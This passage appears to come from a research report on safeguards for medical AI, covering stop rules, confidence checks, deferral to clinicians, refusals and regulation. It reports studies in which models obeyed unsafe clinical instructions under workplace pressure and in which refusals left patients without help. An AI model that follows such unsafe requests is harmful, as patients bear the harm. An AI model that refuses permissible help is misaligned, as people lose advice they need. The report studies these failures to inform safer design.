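None of these rules uses the model's confidence. They are a crude kind of harm detector because they don't estimate how badly a particular patient could be hurt. Their advantage is that they use a source the model didn't write and detect missing information directly, rather than relying on the model to become less sure without it.

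Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with T5 on 1,200 past prescriptions. T5 is an open model from Google, which they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of doctors' directions and verified versions. Human reviewers counted the suggestions that would have caused a near-miss if a technician had used them. T5, which had no stop rules, produced 1.51 times as many of these suggestions as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). But in the roughly 80% of cases where MEDIC made a suggestion, T5 produced only 0.58 times as many as MEDIC (0.33 to 0.92).

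Amazon kept the actual rates confidential, but the ratios show where the errors were. The table sets MEDIC's total at 100 and assumes that MEDIC causes no near-miss when it makes no suggestion. The last row is a hypothetical combination that the study didn't test.

| System | Near-misses where MEDIC made a suggestion | Near-misses where a rule stopped MEDIC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | 100 | 0 | 100 |
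| T5 without stop rules | 58 | 93 | 151 |
| T5 behind MEDIC's stop rules | 58 | 0 | 58 |

About 60% of T5's near-misses came from the fifth of prescriptions that the rules would have stopped. Its error rate on those was roughly six times as high as on the rest. The multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about four to fourteen, because Amazon rounded the share of prescriptions that passed the rules (80%) to the nearest 20%. Even at the low end, five simple rules identified the cases where the stronger model was more likely to fail. On these figures, the best design would have been the stronger model combined with the rules.

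A good confidence check could have achieved the same result by withholding the fifth of T5's outputs with the lowest confidence. Pais and colleagues found that T5's confidence score was misleadingly high and unsuitable for identifying hard cases. They don't report an AUROC, so it is unclear whether a higher threshold would have helped.

The comparison has two limitations. A prescription that MEDIC declines still needs directions, and the technician who types them can make mistakes that the test didn't count. Also, when pharmacists graded the near-misses by severity, both systems had very few severe ones, and the rules made no statistically significant difference.

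Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, did much worse than either. Even with ten worked examples in its prompt, it produced 4.38 times as many near-misses as MEDIC and 5.87 times as many severe ones. One of its errors added a dose of insulin at bedtime, which could have been lethal. Current models are far stronger, so these ratios are weak evidence about them. But current models may still make errors in the same way, by filling gaps in incomplete directions with plausible details. In a small comparison using invented prescriptions, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro did this too, for example by adding "by mouth" where the doctor had given no route. Adding the database entry to the prompt improved their answers but didn't fix the hardest cases.

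### What the pharmacist contributed

MEDIC then replaced an older system in live use at Amazon Pharmacy, and near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%). The share of prescriptions with a suggestion rose by 18.3%, so the fall didn't come from withholding suggestions more often. Technicians also adopted 28.5% more of the suggestions and edited fewer of them.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could have affected the result. The older system also combined rules with machine learning. The 33% therefore compares two complete systems, and the stop rules' share of it is unknown.

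A near-miss is an error that someone caught, so the count can fall because technicians make fewer errors or because the pharmacist catches fewer of them. Suppose technicians make 100 errors and the pharmacist catches 90. If a new system cuts the errors to 67 and the pharmacist still catches 90%, near-misses fall by a third, to about 60, and about 7 errors reach patients instead of 10. If technicians still make 100 errors but tidy suggestions lead the pharmacist to relax and catch only 60, near-misses also fall by a third, but 40 errors reach patients. The test on past prescriptions makes the first explanation more likely, because reviewers examined every suggestion. But Pais and colleagues had no direct feedback from patients, which could have ruled out the second explanation.

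Pharmacists and other pharmacy specialists also supplied the knowledge for tidying the text, helped label the 1,000 training examples, helped design the five stop rules and curated part of the database. During the live test, specialists reviewed suggestions that technicians had rejected or heavily edited, or that had led to a near-miss, and used them to update the system.

The methotrexate case shows why the pharmacist's final check still mattered. MEDIC's second function compares what the technician typed with what the doctor wrote. It flagged 95.1% of the errors in 795 past near-misses and was especially good at catching wrong frequencies, so it would probably catch a technician who typed "daily" for "weekly". The test contained only known errors, so it gives no false alarm rate, and live performance differed from the 95.1% by an unreported amount. If the doctor had written "daily" by mistake,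 however, the two texts would match. The model's task is to extract what the doctor wrote, errors included, and none of the five rules would fire unless the database listed a frequency for that medicine, so the pharmacist would be the last safeguard.

### Fifteen rules and a clinician

A newer test separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the person behind them. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (2026), Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran applied 15 fixed rules to five models that answered clinical questions. Each model had to attach a "safety card" to its answer, stating the type of advice, its confidence and any missing information. The rules then checked both the card and the answer. One rule blocks any action on the wrong patient's record. Another forbids diagnoses and treatment recommendations in messages to patients. A third requires the model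 to refer the case onward when its stated confidence is low and its advice goes beyond general information. The system therefore contains both a harm detector and a confidence check.

When an answer breaks a rule, the system usually tells the model what to fix and lets it try again, at most twice. If that fails, the system replaces the answer with a message such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The researchers also ran each model without this replacement step, so the user received the last draft whether or not it had passed. The table gives results for 200 scenarios based on hospital records.

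| Model | Rule violations with no checks | With checks and hand-off | With checks but no hand-off | Answers released when hand-off was on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.5% | 3.5% | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5% | 1.0% | 36.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

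All five systems look safe with a hand-off, though for Qwen this is mostly because the system withheld 61% of its answers. Gemma and Claude hardly needed the hand-off, since they could usually correct a draft once the system had pointed out the fault. Qwen often failed to produce the readable safety card that the repair step requires. If no clinician were available, a service would therefore depend much more on its choice of model than you would expect from these rules alone.

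The low violation rates are also partly built in, because the system removes answers that break its rules and the researchers then count the answers that break those rules. A more demanding test is whether a doctor would consider the released answers safe. One emergency physician, who didn't know the system's verdicts, reviewed 50 outputs from a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Across all 2,935 scenarios from three hospitals, that model had a violation rate of 0.0% with hand-off, and the system released 98% of its answers.

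The physician judged 5 of the 30 released answers potentially harmful and rated two of them catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an inappropriate drug. An answer can contain such errors and still satisfy the rules, which check whether it stays within its permitted scope and discloses what is missing. With so few cases and a single reviewer, the true share of harmful answers could plausibly be from 7% to 34%.

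Wu and colleagues don't report how many answers the confidence rule stopped. Their breakdown of violations covers four families of rules, and the confidence rule belongs to a fifth. The rule relies on the confidence score the model puts on its own card, so a harmful error with a high score would satisfy it.

They did test one extra detector, a statistical model trained on 12,376 earlier outputs to predict which answers were risky. Its AUROC was 0.632, below their target of 0.70, and adding it to the repair process brought no further benefit. This is direct but limited evidence on what a second check adds. The detector was weak, and the strict rules already in place may have left it little to find, at least among the faults that the test counted.

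Using a stronger general-purpose model as the extra detector could introduce a different problem, false alarms. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of language models in drug safety. In tests on drug interactions, the models often found most of the real dangers but also raised many false alarms. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude frequently reported interactions that the reference source didn't contain. In other studies, access to reliable drug information reduced such errors. Most of the 83 studies used past records or benchmarks, which makes live trials like MEDIC's more valuable.

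### A reminder in the prompt

All of these systems need extra software, and some need extra models. A much simpler safeguard is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 models at Mount Sinai in New York. In one of their cases, a patient's chart includes a recommendation for repeat blood tests within a week, and the model is asked not to arrange them, to reduce workload. It must choose between four actions, two of which are unsafe. Some versions added pressure, for example by presenting the request as an order from a superior. The sentence added to the prompt was a reminder to verify the request or refer it onward if any choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

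| Cases | Unsafe choices without reminder | Unsafe choices with reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios (501) | 10.6% | 7.2% | 32% |
| Cases based on real discharge notes (100) | 46.6% | 24.5% | 47% |
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% | 39% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of cases, because the real discharge notes produced more than three times as many unsafe choices as the written scenarios. A hospital would probably learn more from the second row than from the headline. (The preprint also gives rates for each kind of pressure, from 14.3% to 16.0% without the reminder. An average of 16.6% can't lie outside that range. The overall figures match the two sets of cases when weighted by size, so the error is probably in the rates by pressure.)

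The study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models, and that the paper calls the work a proof of concept that doesn't estimate risk in real use. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* reports that the researchers tried three wordings and stress that a reminder can't replace clinical oversight. In an earlier Mount Sinai experiment, a cautionary prompt also helped, reducing the rate at which six models repeated or elaborated on invented medical details from 66% to 44% (Medical Economics, 2025).

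These are large effects for one sentence of text. The earlier experiment with stated penalties was less encouraging, since models told they would lose 100 points for a wrong answer still answered almost everything. The results may differ because the danger in the Mount Sinai cases was in the request itself. A model that knows why blood tests matter can recognise the conflict if prompted to look for it. But if a model has wrongly learned that arthritis patients take methotrexate daily, a reminder about patient safety gives it no reason to change the dose.

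The design also does not measure false refusals. Every case contained an unsafe request and two safe alternatives, so a model that referred every case onward would have made no unsafe choices. An operator would need to know how often the same sentence leads a model to question a reasonable instruction.

Repeated sampling would have been of limited use as a backup. When the researchers gave a model the same case ten times, all ten responses fell in the same category in 80.4% of these groups of ten. Some of the other groups switched between safe and unsafe choices, and a confidence check could catch those, but it would pass a group that was unsafe every time.

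### The missing experiment

To measure what each check adds, a test must run the same requests under four conditions: no checks, the confidence check alone, the harm detector alone, and both together. None of these tests reports results for all four.

| Test | No checks | Confidence check only | Harm detector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | Planned, no result given | Speed of an outside product only | Yes |
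| Pais and colleagues | Yes, with T5 | No | Yes, with a different model | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Omar and colleagues | Yes | No | No, a reminder instead | No |

If the checks only release or withhold answers, researchers can test every condition on the same drafts. They generate one draft per request, run both checks on it and record both verdicts. In the earlier example of 200 harmful drafts and two checks with overlapping mistakes, both checks would stop 108 drafts, only the detector would stop 32, only the confidence check would stop 12, and 48 would get past both. These four counts are enough to work out the results for every condition. Systems that rewrite drafts or add a reminder to the prompt need separate runs because they change the drafts.

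Two checks with fixed thresholds will always stop at least as many harmful answers as one, because they withhold more. A fair test therefore compares the pair with a stricter confidence check that refuses the same number of good answers, which is 1,421 in the example. If the stricter check lets through fewer than 48 harmful answers, the detector isn't worth adding. The many unanimous errors in the radiology test make that result unlikely.

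The requests should be sincere questions, with right and wrong answers on the same dangerous subjects, as in a test of a claim checker. The wrong answers should be ones a model actually gave. At least two specialists should grade the severity of each wrong answer without knowing either check's verdict, because the two radiologists disagreed widely about risk.

The main obstacle to these tests is the sample size they require. Measuring the detector's catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 harmful answers that have already passed the confidence check. Researchers need about 4,600 requests to get that many if such answers make up 8% of requests, as in the radiology test, and about 46,000 if they make up 0.8%, as in the example. They could use fewer requests by collecting questions that models are known to get wrong, and then measure false refusals on a second, ordinary sample.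 Demir's legal questions, some of which have the right holding removed, are an example of how to build the difficult set in another field.

A hospital that already uses both checks could start with its own records, provided that it runs both on every draft. Many systems stop as soon as the first check blocks a draft, so their records don't show whether the second would have blocked it too. With both results for every draft, the hospital's pharmacists could grade a sample from each of the four groups, beginning with the answers that both checks passed.

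## Experiments on what people do when the system withholds an answer

Most tests of abstention don't measure what happens after the system withholds an answer, but the patient still needs to know what to do. The value of a blank, a warning or a handover to a person depends on the decision that follows. Chow's rule assigns abstention a fixed loss, A, but experiments with clinicians and lay users suggest that the real loss varies with who receives the blank and how they interpret it.

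### Clinicians and a partly silent AI

Researchers who evaluate abstention usually record what doctors decide without AI and assume they would decide the same way when an AI abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a preregistered, randomised experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

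Each clinician treated nine patients from a pool of 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, for which the standard treatments are antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively. A patient can have any combination of these causes, so every case involved three separate decisions. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100 and could be right about one and wrong about another.

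The first three cases had no AI assistance. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's scores and 134 to see a version that replaced misleading scores with the message "the model defers to you". Before they could continue, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral gives no information about whether the patient has the condition. The table covers only the decisions on which the AI was wrong, or nearly always wrong.

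| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding incorrect scores removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

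The rise in missed treatments is statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. The main analysis compares each version of the AI only with the cases without AI, so it doesn't establish that 55% is a real improvement on 50%.

### Why the silence was not neutral

When a patient had a condition and the AI was wrong about it, the AI's score had indicated that the condition was unlikely. Clinicians who saw such scores missed 41% of the needed treatments, and clinicians who saw only that the AI had deferred missed 42%. On average, the second group acted as if a deferral were a negative test result.

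Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Despite the compulsory question, some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing. They may also have focused on the scores still on the screen. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a blank for pneumonia may think less about pneumonia. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment, where the AI showed either its whole prediction or nothing, abstaining did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Withholding a whole plan may therefore be safer than withholding one line of it, but neither experiment compared the two.

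Experience with similar tools seemed to help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferrals. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its starting level of 61%. This makes training worth trying, but it is weak evidence that training would work, because the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between subgroups. Medical training alone did not prevent the increase in missed treatments, which was 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

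The clinicians answered an online survey about written cases, without the pressure of a real ward. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change, but tiredness would probably have increased unneeded treatments as well as missed ones.

The withholding rule was also unrealistically accurate. The researchers used the right diagnoses to choose which 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold, and only about 10% of those 28 were correct. A real confidence check would leave many wrong predictions on the screen and hide many more correct ones. Finally, the AI was a chest X-ray model combined with a model of patient records, not a language model, and it gave scores without written reasoning. A language model could explain what it had left out, which might reduce the effect, or argue fluently for the rest of its plan, which might increase it.

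### When no answer is the more harmful one

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measures the harm of inaction. Its benchmark, which has since been revised, contains 100 cases based on questions that doctors sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, and 1,000 variants of those cases. For every case, three physicians rated the possible actions (4,249 in total) on a scale from harmful to necessary. A treatment plan can therefore fail by commission, when it recommends a harmful action, or by omission, when it leaves out a necessary one.

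The 2026 revision covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

Claim checkers can miss omissions, which is a serious problem. To catch a forgotten referral, a harm detector would need information about what a good plan for that patient must include.

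The 37% figure also suggests when refusing does more harm than good. If nobody takes over the withheld cases and they resemble the average case, refusing reduces severe harm only when more than 37% of the withheld answers would have been severely harmful. Suppose the best system answers 1,000 of these cases, and 29 answers could cause severe harm. A check withholds 50 answers, including 20 of the 29. If nobody takes over those 50 cases, inaction could cause severe harm in 18 or 19 of them, which nearly offsets the benefit of withholding the 20 potentially harmful answers. If a clinician whose plans carry that risk 5% of the time takes them over, only two or three of the 50 patients remain at risk.

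A refusal would probably harm a chat service's patients less than this suggests. The benchmark's questions came from doctors who already wanted a specialist's help, so few of the cases were trivial, and a patient who gets no answer can often phone a pharmacy. The physicians also rated potential harm rather than observing actual harm. However, the automatic grading often counted a step as omitted when the plan implied it without stating it. This makes the models look worse but doesn't change the figure for doing nothing, so the true gap between the two may be wider.

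### Doctors who left out good advice

NOHARM also includes a randomised study in which 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases. They used ordinary references for two cases, a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two, in varying order. Their plans were graded in the same way as the models' plans.

Plans scored modestly higher on average in both conditions that allowed AI, but doctors with AI still scored below leading models working alone. Some doctors didn't use the AI at all. Those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and exchanging more messages didn't predict a better plan. The transcripts show that doctors left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's own advice,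 because the doctors and the model tended to omit different things. However, the scoring rewards completeness, and the doctors may have had good reasons for leaving some items out.

No system withheld an answer in this study, but the condition with ordinary references resembles a handover in which the doctor gets the case back with no advice, and it produced the lowest scores. Such a handover loses the model's useful suggestions along with the dangerous one, which is an argument for removing only the dangerous item. However, Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians may read the omission as a "no". A designer could try to get both benefits by keeping the rest of the plan and replacing the dangerous item with a question the doctor must answer, such as "Does this patient need antibiotics?", though neither experiment tested this.

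### Asking before handing over

A system that asks for a missing fact might avoid both answering wrongly and deferring. Yang and Wu tested Qwen on the same 200 situations with and without the option to ask. If it asked, it received one more item from the patient's record and then had to diagnose or defer. The counts in the second column were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
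|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The number of wrong diagnoses barely changed, but many individual outcomes did. With the wider choice, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, but the totals imply that it made at least 12 new ones. Only one of the 14 became a right diagnosis, and the other 13 ended in a handover. Of the 63 abstentions, 15 became right diagnoses, but Qwen no longer gave the right diagnosis in 43 of the 105 cases it had got right.

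Some of this loss comes from the test's set-up. When Qwen asked for more information even though the record was already complete, the test recorded no diagnosis, whereas a real patient could have answered another question.

The researchers also checked whether Qwen asked good questions by comparing the item it chose with one picked at random from the same record. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after seeing the item it chose and 57% of the time after seeing a random one. About 65% of the diagnoses were right in the first case and 67% in the second. The facts Qwen chose seem to have made it more willing to answer without making its answers more reliable, though 105 comparisons are too few to be certain. A system that asks questions should therefore not treat a rise in confidence as proof that the question helped.

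The synthetic records include the correct diagnosis but don't specify whether the system should diagnose, ask or defer. The test can't show whether any particular deferral was sensible, or what a clinician would have done with it.

### Lay users after a refusal

Patients who use a chat service have no medical training and seem to dislike refusals more than errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each question came with a true answer, a false answer or, in most groups, sometimes a refusal. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones.

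People who never saw a refusal gave answers, true and false combined, an average score of 3.38 on a five-point scale. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the average score for refusals to 1.91. When four were refusals, the same reasons raised it only to 1.41, and that increase could be due to chance.

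Refusals also didn't increase participants' trust in the system. Participants rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, so they didn't take a refusal as a sign of higher standards. Their overall opinion of the system stayed about the same, which is somewhat reassuring for operators. But participants had nothing at stake, and the study measured ratings rather than what people would do about their own medicines.

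Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on people's ratings may learn to answer with a guess when it should abstain. Partial answers may ease this conflict between what people prefer and the need to abstain. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study with 480 users, reports that people preferred partial compliance to a refusal, with or without an explanation. For a patient on methotrexate, a partial answer might explain that the schedule depends on the condition and that a pharmacist must confirm it before the next tablet.

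Chat logs give some evidence of what people do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations that opened with nearly identical requests, some refused and some answered by the same model. Of the 13 comparisons precise enough to interpret, seven showed that a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. One of those six estimates pointed towards more messages, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users who retried the refused request.

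A moderation tool gave all of these requests at least a slight risk score. A refusal has worked if someone who wants to do harm gives up, but it may have failed if a worried patient does. The logs don't record where people went after giving up.

Interviews fill part of that gap for mental health. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. When one man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, which he found patronising. Another user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal, so the conversation continued on a system with different safeguards.

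The professionals viewed refusals more favourably and generally supported referring people to human care, but one warned that a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital, was angry at first but later decided that the chatbot had been right to send him for help. Others found the suggested services hard to reach or feared that a crisis line would send the police. Because the sample was small and self-selected, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, the study can show how refusals go wrong but can't estimate how often they do.

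### Reviewers who face many false alarms

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. The review describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which about 44 (92%) were later found to be clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system, and a more selective version cut the number of alerts by 75%.

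An override is not necessarily a mistake. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that the clinician may be dismissing a duplicate alert or a known exception. Clinicians may also dismiss an alert because of its timing. One interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one specific purpose and dismissing an alert about something else.

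Clinicians who routinely override false alerts may overlook true ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Some of this evidence is self-reported, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

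*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that people make a different kind of error when most of the cases a system hands them have the same answer. In the experiment, 226 people classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, using images that a deferral system had passed to humans. They classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were the majority. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have doubted themselves and switched to the other answer when they shouldn't have.

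Alert fatigue would predict the opposite, that people miss the rare case. But the participants were lay people who had no feedback and may have expected an even split, while a nurse knows from experience that most alerts are false. A new reviewer might therefore reject too many good drafts, and a tired one might approve too many bad ones. Both findings contradict the common assumption that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the system hands over.

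### What a second check adds for the person who takes over

None of these experiments showed people the output of two checks, so the effect on them has to be inferred. The most predictable effect is more work for reviewers. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, a confidence check alone withholds 1,100 answers, of which 120 are harmful. Adding a harm detector whose mistakes overlap with those of the confidence check raises the total to 1,573, of which 152 are harmful. The reviewer gets 43% more cases, and the share that is harmful stays at about one in ten.

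The detector's benefit then depends on whether the reviewer stays attentive. Suppose that a reviewer with 1,100 cases overlooks 5% of the harmful drafts. Patients then receive 86 harmful answers, 80 that passed the confidence check and 6 that the reviewer missed. With both checks, 48 harmful answers pass the software, and the total is again 86 if the reviewer overlooks 25% of the 152 harmful drafts withheld for review. A pharmacist who checks every answer faces the same problem, so an operator should measure the reviewers' miss rate before and after adding a detector.

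A second check could also make a handover harder to interpret. Low confidence means the system has little evidence either way, whereas a danger flag is evidence against something specific in the draft. Suppose a pharmacist receives the methotrexate question with only a note that the system has deferred. If the model was unsure of the schedule, the pharmacist only needs to look it up. If the detector found a daily dose in a draft based on the patient's records, the pharmacist should also find out whether the patient is already taking the tablets every day. Clinicians in the respiratory experiment seem to have read every withheld answer as a "no", which would often be right after a danger flag but wrong after a confidence check.

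For patients, the two reasons also call for different wording. The chatbot users Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred messages about the system's limits to messages implying that they had done something wrong. If a patient asks an innocent question and the system drafts a bad answer, a notice about unsafe content wrongly blames the patient. Operators who suspect misuse have a reason to stay vague, since a precise explanation helps an attacker rephrase the request, but that reason doesn't apply to an error in the system's own draft.

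Researchers could test this by giving clinicians identical cases and randomly varying whether the message that withholds an answer gives no reason, reports low confidence, or names a danger. They should count missed and unneeded treatments separately, because the respiratory experiment found a clear rise in missed treatments but no significant change in overall accuracy.

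## Laws, company rules and pilots that limit high-stakes use

Lawmakers, regulators and companies can bar an AI system from a task or allow it only under certain conditions. In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises that when a system presents an unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, organisations should stop developing and using it until they can manage the risk. Organisations decide for themselves what is unacceptable, and the framework sets no confidence level or detection rate below which they should stop.

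Authorities and companies limit high-stakes use by banning it, requiring a person to review the output, permitting only a short list of tasks, or releasing a system in stages. Many rules combine several of these methods, but few depend on the system's confidence.

### A ban on AI therapy

Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for supporting tasks such as preparing notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate therapeutically with clients, write treatment plans without their review and approval, or "detect emotions or mental states". The state's professional regulator, IDFPR, can investigate suspected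 violations, and each confirmed violation carries a fine of up to $10,000 (IDFPR, 2025).

The Act mentions neither confidence checks nor harm detectors, so adding them does not make an AI therapist legal. The clause on mental states could also stop a therapist from using a harm detector, since software that searches a client's messages for signs of suicidal thinking arguably detects a mental state. In Utah, by contrast, a prescription service called August AI screens patients for suicidality before it authorises a refill, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

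The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It may therefore have little effect on people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot at home, as many of the users in Tang and colleagues' study did. The Act also doesn't require anyone to track crises, complaints or moves to other chatbots, so it will be hard to tell whether the ban has made people safer.

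Other states have passed narrower laws. California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from functioning as licensed health professionals and restricts marketing that suggests clinical expertise, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Another law firm, Holland & Knight, counts about 40 states with laws on how far clinicians may use AI in care.

### Required human review

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of the uses it classes as high-risk. These include scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and helping judges to research and interpret the law. Many medical devices also qualify. Developers must design these systems so that a person can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

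The Act also requires developers to manage risks and declare their systems' accuracy. It doesn't specifically require a confidence check or a separate harm detector, although a developer could use either to meet these duties. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Even on the original timetable, organisations would have had only a few months' experience of them.

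The Act warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People can show this bias even when they have the authority to overrule the system. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were free to ignore the AI, but they still made less accurate decisions about written cases when it showed them wrong scores.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises that lawyers must verify the output of generative AI tools, and that the amount of review required depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who files a brief that misstates a holding therefore can't blame the model. The opinion relies on lawyers to catch such errors and sets no standard for the software.

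Companies have written similar rules. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as credit, insurance, law and medicine. Some news reports described the update more broadly, saying that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice, but OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed.

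In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask questions about them. OpenAI says the product is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. It fits the policy only if there is a workable line between health information and tailored advice. A patient who connects her records and asks how often to take her methotrexate is close to that line, and no professional reviews the answer before she reads it. The policy mainly governs how people use the service and doesn't require either kind of check on an answer.

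ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its non-binding list of health technology hazards for 2026. Misuse mostly means relying on a general chatbot for medical decisions that nobody has validated it for, so the main danger is error rather than malice. In one of ECRI's examples, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode used in electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns.

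### Lists of permitted tasks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its limits on what software does and who uses it. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a health professional's decision can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption.

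*Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) describes updated FDA guidance on these tools, released on January 6, 2026, that relaxed key device requirements. One change gives more freedom to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A tool that shows a physician the weekly methotrexate schedule, along with the leaflet it came from, could therefore avoid device regulation. The exemption relies on the physician to catch a wrong dose and doesn't depend on the model's confidence or a separate detector.

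Utah uses much more specific lists. The state can agree not to enforce certain rules against one company for a limited time so that the company can test an AI service under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer could do great harm or harm that is hard to undo. The office makes this judgement about severity before the system handles any requests. All the prescribing pilots exclude controlled substances, and the office has also excluded emergency care and patients in unstable condition. Each prescription-renewal pilot has its own list of roughly 20 to 200 permitted drugs.

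The longest list belongs to a company called Doctronic. Its original agreement covered 192 drugs but not methotrexate, so the system can't renew methotrexate, however high its confidence or convincing the patient's answers. The limit works like the fixed rule on methotrexate orders, but it blocks renewal of every drug that isn't on the list, including those whose hazards nobody has thought about.

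The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding, while stopping them can lead to a stroke. Clinicians renew these drugs routinely, but errors in routine renewals can still be severe. The state later dropped two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

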